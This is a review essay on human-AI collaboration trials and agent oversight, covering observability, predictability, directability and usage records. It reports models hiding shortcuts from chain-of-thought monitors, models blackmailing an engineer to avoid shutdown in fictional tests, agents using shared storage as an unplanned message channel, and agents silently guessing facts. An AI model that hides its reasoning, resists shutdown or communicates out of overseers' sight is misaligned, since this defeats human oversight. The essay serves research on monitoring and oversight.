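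*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found synergy in deciding how much stock to order. In every arm, a conventional algorithm first made a recommendation. Then either a person decided, a language model decided, or the model advised and a person decided. People advised by the model scored 0.534, about 10% more than the better of the other two arms, which scored 0.484 (p = 0.0001). People had the final say here, as they did in most of the experiments where the combination did worse than the better party alone, so giving people the final say doesn't rule out synergy.

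Other comparisons leave out an arm or overstate how well people do. In *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), 20 experts who were free to use agents did better at office tasks than agents working alone, at every level of difficulty. The experts weren't tested without agents, so they might have done just as well unaided. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) compares AI working alone, including the coding agent Claude Code, with 29 teams in a data-science competition. The AI fell well short of the top teams, but the best of 29 teams could beat the AI even if the average team did worse than it.

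Speed and cost matter as well as quality. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared 48 workers with four agent systems on 16 tasks and found the agents 88% to 97% faster and 90% to 96% cheaper, so a person's contribution has to be worth the extra time and money. Workers who used AI to help with steps in their usual way of working became 24.3% faster. Those who had AI automate the work became 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the results. This fits Dekker and Woods's earlier argument that handing over a task changes the work that remains. These two speed differences come from workers using AI in different ways within their own routines, so they may partly reflect differences between the workers or their tasks.

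### A planned division of work in breast screening

The largest trial of a planned division of work tested an AI system for mammography screening, not a language model. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. For half of them, two radiologists read each scan, the standard procedure. For the other half, the AI system sorted the scans into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and helped the radiologists look for cancer, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

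Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, according to epocrates. Interim results had already shown that radiologists did 44% less reading with AI, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

Doctors also counted interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This showed that the AI procedure was no worse, but not that it was better. The rates amount to about 82 and 93 women. Combined with the detection percentages, they imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. The detection percentage therefore rose mostly because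 screening found about 80 more cancers, and less because about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing so slowly that the next screening would have caught them in time. However, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that women in the AI group were less likely to be diagnosed with aggressive or advanced cancer in the following two years.

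This is strong evidence that a well-planned division of work can both improve results and save labour. A designer starting from interdependence could claim it as a success because the AI directs the radiologists' attention to where a second opinion is most useful. A designer who uses autonomy levels could also claim it, because the AI has a high level of autonomy for analysing scans and a low one for deciding what to do about them. The trial compared the whole procedure with standard practice and didn't vary what the radiologists could see, predict or change. It also had no AI-alone arm, so it can't show synergy.

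### How the human contribution changes as models improve

When a task has right and wrong answers, a person can raise an AI's score by at most the AI's error rate. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) therefore excluded one set of factual questions from their analysis of combined answers in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, answered 98.3% of them correctly, leaving at most 1.7 percentage points for people to add.

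On the remaining questions, which tested knowledge, reasoning over long texts and the ability to spot deception, the AI got 68.9% right and a majority vote among several people got 49.9%. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between the two answers would have reached about 78%. The rules Xu and colleagues tried, which relied on how confident the people and the AI were, reached 69.3% at best. They barely improved on the AI alone because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. This is a failure of observability, since people could learn little from the AI's confidence about when to step in.

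Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with reasons, on the questions where it was least confident. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions, and accuracy did not improve significantly where the AI was wrong. The researchers then split questions into parts and gave people the parts where the AI's confidence was low. This helped with long texts and factual searches but not with spotting deception, perhaps because breaking up the conversation removed the signs of deception.

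*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), a larger study, found the same weakness in 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks related to overseeing AI. With the kinds of assistance it tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. Overall accuracy can therefore be a misleading measure for people whose main job is to catch an agent's mistakes.

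Riedl and Weidmann's data allow a rough comparison of a weaker model, Llama, with a stronger one, GPT-4o. Adding each model's average boost to people's solo score gives about 72% for people working with Llama and 80% for people working with GPT-4o. The person therefore added about 33 points to Llama's solo score, but only about nine to GPT-4o's.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes how the contribution could disappear altogether. In its mathematical model, an AI of ability $\tau_A$ can produce synergy only if

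$$\tau_{\text{aug}}(\lambda) < \tau_A < \tau_{\text{auto}}(\lambda)$$

An AI whose ability is below $\tau_{\text{aug}}$ misleads the person more than it helps, and one above $\tau_{\text{auto}}$ does better without the person. The range between these two thresholds narrows as the overlap between what the person and the AI know, $\lambda$, increases. When the overlap is small, even a weak AI can produce synergy.

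By this account, people will contribute longest where they know something the AI doesn't. A radiologist looking at the same image as the AI has little to add once the AI reads images better. The traveller who hates museums can still usefully tell the agent so, however good it becomes, unless it can find out some other way. The engineer who knew what the sales team kept in the "fax" field also had information the AI lacked.

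The human contribution has probably shrunk on well-defined questions, but nobody knows how much it has shrunk in long, open-ended work. Most of the trials with language models used GPT-4o or a model of similar age, and none of the trials with all three arms used a frontier agent from late 2026. The average loss in the meta-analyses was larger for generative AI (−0.35) than for earlier systems (−0.23), but the margins of error overlap and the tasks differed. No one has yet repeated one of these trials with each new generation of agents, using the same tasks and similar participants.

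## Tests of whether language-model agents can be observed, predicted and directed

Most of the trials that compared people alone, AI alone and both together measured only the quality of the work. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 tested more directly whether agents can be observed, predicted and directed, for example by asking people to find an agent's mistakes, or by training a model for one kind of situation and testing it in another. A few studies also tested common ground, mostly among agents.

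### Following an agent's work

Magentic-UI is an interface for an agent that uses a web browser on someone's behalf. It shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, screenshots, and summaries of groups of actions. Users can edit the plan, take over the browser, and approve or reject irreversible actions. In principle, it supports both observability and directability well. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested Magentic-UI and some alternatives in three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

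In the first study, people ran three tasks at once. Among the attempts that finished without technical trouble, one of nine pizza orders was wrong, as were five of 10 lists of tuna recipes and 10 of 12 calculations of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. The participant with the wrong pizza order believed the log entry showing that the agent had added three items, although the basket held only two.

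Participants found the full record long and repetitive, especially when they came back to it after doing something else. For the second study, the researchers therefore wrote shorter summaries by hand in three styles. People used them to judge whether the agent's finished answers were correct:

| Style of summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
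| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

The checklist showed what had to be true for the answer to be right and what the agent had assumed, such as that a family buying a museum membership would bring no guests. The styles were tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. The reasons people gave are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's steps looked reasonable. A flowchart shows little besides those steps, which can look reasonable even when the agent has misread a price.

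In the third study, people used either Magentic-UI's usual record or a version that added the checklist and linked each item to its evidence. They judged 73% of answers correctly with the usual record and 77% with the new version. With the new version, they took an average of 230 seconds to catch a wrong answer, compared with 271 with the usual record. But when they missed a wrong answer, they were more confident in their judgement with the new version, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

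The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each version. Accuracy rose only because they rejected two fewer correct answers. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a real benefit, and the time saved could also be due to chance.

The trouble was partly that the checklist could show only what the agent had recorded. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the person saw a green tick. Fong's robot had a similar weakness, since it asked for help only with obstacles it recognised as doubtful.

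Researchers can measure this side of observability by the share of an agent's mistakes that people catch. Asking people how well informed they feel is easier but can mislead, because the new display made people more confident without increasing the share of mistakes they caught. The questionnaire by Attig and colleagues has the same limitation, but it also has a version for rating human partners, so researchers could at least use it to compare how cooperative an agent and a colleague seem.

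Some participants wanted to question the agent about its choices instead of reading more. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose something like this in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. Their ideal model would track what the user understands and adjust its explanations to match. They haven't tested the idea, and they acknowledge that it might miss important behaviour and depends on the model cooperating. It would also be hard to evaluate, because the user's replies are part of the method and two users would rarely have the same conversation.

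### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. A person, or more often another model, can read it for signs of trouble. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in this monitoring but warned that it may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

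According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and final answers. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) published most of the test data behind that work, along with code for its main measure:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

The true positive rate is the share of bad runs that the monitor catches, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless runs that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of bad runs and clears 90% of harmless ones scores 0.72, the product of the two rates. A monitor that flags every run scores 0 because it clears no harmless ones.

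A developer can easily make a model's written reasoning less informative, as a training run at Google shows. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small run, separate from any product, in which the penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to passages quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% rarer during the run, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, a monitor that relied on the reasoning would miss about four times as many as before.

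In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It suggests that a developer who trains for reasoning that looks good can't expect it to stay informative.

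Readable reasoning may also become scarcer as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two abilities that could make reasoning less useful to a monitor. The first is how much a model can work out without writing anything down, which increases as base models get better at predicting text. The second is how well a model can control what its reasoning contains, which can increase with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with training on text written by other models. The paper calls these measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) similarly reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in the models the institute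 tests before release.

Tests can arrive too late to guide a release. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its reasoning better than any current model, but nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet. This ability also makes a model easier to direct in one respect but harder to observe, because reasoning written however the user asks is weaker evidence of what the model is doing.

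### Admitting ignorance

A partner can step in more easily if an agent makes clear when it doesn't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses when it can't answer a question correctly.

| Model | Setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum effort | 59% |
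| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 4% |

The first figure is from November 2026, and the others are from the firm's October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

*Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) describes Carbon as the frontier model least likely to hallucinate, but a model that guesses less often when it doesn't know the answer can still give more wrong answers. Suppose one model knows 80 answers out of 100 and guesses wrongly at half of the rest, giving 10 wrong answers. Another knows only 40 and guesses wrongly at a fifth of the rest, giving 12. The second model is better at admitting what it doesn't know, but its users have more reason to check its answers, because 12 out of 52 are wrong, compared with 10 out of 90 for the first. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*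 (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, despite its high guessing rate, answered more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2.

Admitting ignorance doesn't seem to require a less capable model. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60 on Artificial Analysis's general index of ability and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59, but their guessing rates are 11% and 50%. The difference probably reflects how the two companies train their models. It is less clear how far a low guessing rate carries over to agents at work, because a model that declines to guess an obscure date in a quiz might still make up a child's ticket price when it needs a number to finish a calculation.

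### Predicting what an agent will do

The simplest test of predictability is to give a model the same question repeatedly. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, in which Google DeepMind measures the share of easy questions that a model gets right every time. The best model, from a rival company, scored 92.4%, so it got about one easy question in 13 wrong at least once. The score counts errors that always occur and occasional ones alike as failures, although a person can plan around the errors that always occur.

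It is harder to predict what a model will do in situations unlike those it trained on. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where a model had a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of text (measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words) and compared how often it misbehaved:

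| Additional training | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| About the same amount, with the AI also explaining its values | 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of an AI advising people on *their* ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result gives the most reason to hope that agents can be predicted. In those examples, the model only gave advice in a chat and never faced a dilemma itself, but training on them still changed what it did when it had tools and a goal of its own. The quality of the advice mattered greatly. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19%.

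Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A user who relied on the blackmail test would have expected better behaviour than the model showed elsewhere. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which few users would expect to matter.

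In a related experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing how they should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on identical examples could still end up with different values, depending on the documents. Examples alone therefore don't determine how a model will behave in new cases, and a written description can help a developer influence that behaviour.

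Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, in which some training carried over and some didn't. Developers can train for predictability, but they need tests unlike the training data to know whether they have succeeded. These experiments measured behaviour, so they can't show whether predictability makes a model less capable.

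Users also need to foresee an agent's mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that the Magentic-UI agent's assumption about where a visitor lived differed between two Seattle attractions. The children's museum lists all its prices on one page, and the agent consistently assumed that the visitor lived in Washington State. At the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box, it consistently assumed that the visitor lived elsewhere. A user who guessed that the agent avoids extra clicks could predict both assumptions. A user who had used it only for the museum would expect the wrong price at the aquarium.

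Several participants thought they could learn such habits with more practice. But the sessions lasted only an hour, and people judged what the agent had done instead of predicting where it would go wrong. A researcher could show users a task, ask them to predict the agent's mistakes, and then run the agent. Repeating this test after a month would show whether experience improves their predictions. The earlier finding that feedback is associated with better joint results gives some reason to think it does.

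### Changing an agent's course

The easiest way to let people direct an agent is to let them edit its plan before it starts, but people often don't yet know what they want. Five of the 12 people in the first Magentic-UI study changed their goal after seeing some results, for example by adding dishes once they had seen the menu. Others changed the format of the result or asked for a comparison of several shops. Taking part in planning also may not help people judge when to rely on the agent. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues in which taking part did not lead people to trust the agent appropriately.

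Participants liked the agent's clarifying questions, and half wanted more. One who had asked for restaurant recommendations would have liked questions about budget and diet. Two preferred to get all the questions at once. But an agent that asked about every choice, including which websites to trust, would be exhausting, and it couldn't settle everything at the start because many choices appear only once the work has begun. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the agent interrupt the user about the important choices and list the rest as assumptions, but they leave open how to decide which are important.

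Correcting an agent midway worked less well. Two participants noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington. They asked it for resident prices, but it failed to provide them. More generally, the agent struggled to backtrack and adapt to new requests. Four participants wanted to return to the step where something had gone wrong, change it and let the agent continue from there. IHMC's operators had needed much the same control over the script for picking up the hose.

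The approval step was also too narrow. When the agent asked for permission to act, four participants wanted to suggest an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting its proposal. On Feng and colleagues' scale, these users had the approver's power to say yes or no, but they couldn't easily approve a purchase and ask for a different shop.

It is harder to show that directability helps than that people want it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite tests of Magentic-UI and two similar systems, Cocoa and CowPilot, in which agents did better when people could step in than when the agents worked alone. Those comparisons change several things at once, since a person who steps in also brings knowledge and may do some of the work. The Collaborative Gym experiment kept the agent the same and let people interrupt at any time, which improved satisfaction more clearly than quality. Communication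 errors occurred in 65% of that workspace's sessions with real users.

A more direct measure would be the share of corrections that an agent carries out fully without damaging the parts that were already right. Researchers could give the same correction early and late in a task to see how soon it becomes too late to redirect the agent. Developers could then train agents on such cases. The main drawback would probably be the extra time, as in the simulated Collaborative Gym sessions, where agents that consulted a user finished fewer tasks. A more capable agent might be better at working out what a correction implies for the rest of the job, so directability need not decline as ability grows.

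### Common ground in a building game

*Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a building game to test how language models share what they know. Three "directors" each see a different side of a structure made of large Lego blocks, and nobody sees the whole design. The directors have to tell a "builder" which blocks to place.

In a recording of people playing the game, one director describes a block without making clear what colour is beneath it. The builder asks, "Which one's this color? Green?" Another director confirms that the bottom one is green, and the builder removes a block to reach the one below. By asking, the builder fills a gap in common ground that the first director may not have noticed.

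VanderHoeven and colleagues formalise a good instruction using rules of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers should be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as necessary. Let *U* be everything the instruction could be taken to mean, *D* what the director privately knows about the design, and *W* what is already true of the board. A builder can fully recover the director's meaning only if

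$$\frac{|U \cap D|}{|U \cup (D \setminus W)|} = 1$$

Suppose a director's view is missing only a blue block in the middle. "Put a blue block in the middle" scores 1, while "Put a blue block next to the red one" scores ½ if there is a free space on each side of the red block. The formula is strict because an instruction also loses points for omitting any other missing block the director can see, even though the builder can place only one block per turn.

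A single model playing the builder, with every view of the design, completed 92% to 93% of the structure. Four copies playing the separate roles, each also with every view, completed only 40% to 46% within 20 turns. Both figures include blocks that were already in place at the start of some games. Having to instruct each other therefore made the task much harder for the models, but the drop probably overstates this effect because the single builder also received a list of three correct moves at each step. The models were GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, which are small and no longer current.

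The scoring of individual turns shows how hard this kind of cooperation is to train. A builder gets one point for asking for clarification and at least two for making any legal move, even if it puts the wrong block in the wrong place. A developer who used this score as a reward could easily teach a model to make a move when it should ask for clarification.

### Teams of agents

In a much larger test, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of agents in a survival game called ALEM, where they explore, make tools, trade and fight. Some tasks require agents to act at the same time, and others require one agent to finish what another started. Each agent has a speciality and succeeds at jobs outside it with probability 1 − α, where α sets the difficulty. On the hardest setting, α is 0.9, so an agent succeeds at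 another's job one time in ten.

Thirteen models earned on average about 6% of the possible reward on that setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the reward for ordinary tasks but only 4.2% for coordination. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% for ordinary tasks and 17.5% for coordination. GPT-5.4 traded more than any other model but seldom revived fallen teammates, so frequent trading didn't mean that the team worked well together. Three of the researchers, playing as a team, earned 22.1% of the total reward in a single session, after using fewer than a twentieth of the available steps.

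As in the Overcooked experiment, ability predicted coordination poorly, at least for these models, which are older than GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4. But ability doesn't seem to come at the expense of coordination, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at both. Communication contributed more to coordination than memory or reasoning did. Teams that mixed different models made more progress on ordinary tasks than teams of copies but earned less for coordination. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result by Hayler and colleagues, in which frontier agents coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models. Copies may share assumptions that another model or a person lacks, so a developer who tests an agent only with its own copies could easily overestimate how well it builds common ground.

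### Coordination that nobody asked for

Abrahamsson and colleagues studied agents that weren't told they had partners. In one run, an agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and multiply the result by the digit sum of 659838, which it didn't have but another agent did. Two other agents had unrelated arithmetic problems. All four could save notes in the same place, but the instructions presented it to each agent as part of its own workspace.

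The first two agents saved their results, 34 and 39, under the names used in their tasks. When they looked at the notes again, each found the number it lacked, and both submitted the correct answer, 1,326. With shared notes, pairs succeeded in 49 of 50 runs of the original experiment and 47 of 50 runs of a second version that another researcher in the group built independently. When each agent's notes were private, no pair succeeded in either version.

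Whether agents found each other's notes depended largely on one ordinary sentence in their instructions, "check your workspace again before submitting". With it, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read another agent's notes in all 50 runs. Without it, they did so in only one run out of 50, in both versions of the experiment. A few words were enough to direct the agents, but someone who added the sentence to make agents more careful would probably not have predicted that it would also let them work together.

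By Clark's definition, the pair had no common ground, because neither agent had any information that another agent existed. They coordinated through traces left in a shared place, as termites do when building a nest. Agents could also reject a trace they had read. In the same run, one of the agents with an unrelated problem found another agent's answer saved under the name it had used for its own. It noted that the value was incorrect and submitted its own result.

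An interdependence analysis that lists only the messages designers intend agents to exchange can miss some of the relationships between those agents. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend treating any storage that agents share as a communication channel, keeping each agent's part separate and logging how the storage is used. Their experiment followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents used a shared software cache as a message board.

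## Case reports and usage records from deployed agents

Trials that compare people with AI, people alone and AI alone usually cover a short task that the researchers chose. Developers' records cover months of people's own work, often with newer agents, so they can show how supervision changes as people gain experience.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before every action unless the user changed the settings. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45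 seconds.

Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, while experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but part of the increase may occur because users who have turned approvals off can no longer reject a bad command and have to interrupt the agent to stop it. Experienced users may also attempt harder jobs, and people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

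Claude Code's users could correct the agent without shutting it down, which observers on Feng and colleagues' scale cannot do. They most often interrupted it to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions.

The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not have asked at the right moments.

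The longest 0.1% of turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so Anthropic suspects that its models could already handle more independence than people gave them. If so, this is the under-reliance that Bradshaw and colleagues described with the Mars rovers. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from stepping in 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

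People may supervise agents less closely on complex tasks than on simple ones. In other companies' software that used Anthropic's models, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. One likely reason is that complex tasks have too many steps for a person to approve each one. Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved, so the true shares are probably lower.

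### Approving out of habit

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful reviewer would also approve 97 commands out of 100 if only three were harmful, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject a much larger share of the agent's proposed plans, 39%. A plan describes what the agent intends in terms its user can judge, and users may reject one simply to ask for a different approach.

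Anthropic tested people's attention more directly by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request for permission showed a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the same commands past "auto mode", software that checks each action and blocks those it considers risky. The published figures imply the following results:

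| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the software caught 89%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the software alone. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

At the approver level of autonomy, all the testers could reject commands, but they rarely did. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is low enough to cast serious doubt on approving commands one by one as a safeguard.

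Claude Code's auto mode became the default for new sessions on most paid plans in August 2026. This ranks higher on an autonomy scale because the agent now acts without asking. A designer who starts from interdependence would describe the change as moving the job of checking the agent's actions from a person who did it badly to software that does it better, and would then ask what the person still needs to see. If the software blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

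### Oversight that wears out the overseer

The testers' decline fits the argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who use an agent have to pursue their own goal while judging steps that arrive faster than they can read them. Under that load, they take shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also do less of the work themselves, so they gradually lose the skills they need to notice mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which a more capable machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare moments when they have to step in.

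Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse through a feedback loop, though they don't show that this has happened. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions. The second is that better displays would help. They agree, but point out that a tired person still has to read them. The Magentic-UI study gives this reply some support, since a clearer display made people more confident without helping them catch more wrong answers. The third is that well-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They respond that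 nobody has demonstrated the advances this would take, and that agents trained on people's preferences may inherit the judgements of tired people.

The cited evidence that overseers lose skills comes largely from older kinds of automation, studies of people writing essays with AI, and developers' own accounts. The testers' falling catch rate suggests that attention fades within a session, which a break might fix, but it doesn't show a lasting loss of skill. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, which is some evidence against the idea that long use makes people passive, though it doesn't show that they interrupt at the right times.

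The paper's remedies include regular practice without AI, rotation between tasks, and having people record their own judgement before they see the agent's. It also suggests planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them. This would add information missing from approval records, since a 97% approval rate doesn't show how many of the approved requests the user should have rejected. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees.

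### Twice the code, with less review

In June 2025, a software company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to double their output of code changes within a year by using AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, but the way it reviewed code changed greatly:

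| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly code changes per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that another person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that AI software reviewed | 19% | 84% |

AI may not explain the whole increase. He et al. compared AI-using developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI had raised a developer's output about 1.5 times. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so even this estimate is uncertain.

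The company's total number of changes grew 3.1 times, while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. If the percentages in the table cover about the same period, the number of changes that no other person reviewed grew roughly ninefold:

$$3.1 \times \frac{100 - 68}{100 - 89} \approx 9$$

The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But someone has to notice a fault before undoing it, and fewer people were now reading the code. He and colleagues also warn that the measure misses many defects and any difficulty in maintaining the code later.

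*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related code in public projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the code changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did show signs of it, though this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. For people running fleets of agents, the review rate was below 30%.

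More than half of the gap between 80% and 30% existed before the agents. The group using fleets already had a review rate of only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic coding tools were in use. Perhaps they worked on small projects with few colleagues, or were senior enough that nobody checked their work. Their review rate has fallen further since then.

### Whether human review is the bottleneck

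Writing more code doesn't necessarily produce more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting site. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people used them. With all the tools together, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (versions offered to users).

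Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and launching apps. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If both matter equally at some stage of production, this gives

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

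Here *A* is what the AI supplies, *H* is human effort and *Y* is the output of that stage. If *A* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. Doubling *A* alone raises *Y* by 21%, and even an unlimited *A* raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are just for illustration, but the example shows how speeding up an agent could soon stop making a team faster.

This makes people a plausible bottleneck, but it doesn't show that the bottleneck is review. Someone also has to decide what to build and when to release it, and a team that releases once a month may put more into each release. Reviewing a finished change is also different from approving each command. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) argues that checking every command becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or several run at once. A company could drop those checks and still review the finished code.

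At the company He and colleagues studied, changes written by AI took about 20% longer to get from a person's first review to merging than comparable changes by the same developer. Review slowed the work, but the company still doubled its output by letting software do more of the reviewing. The company could therefore relax the limit set by human review, though the harm from doing so may take years to appear.

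Faster review might not have made the software more useful either. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. Either many of the extra apps weren't very good or people hadn't found them yet.

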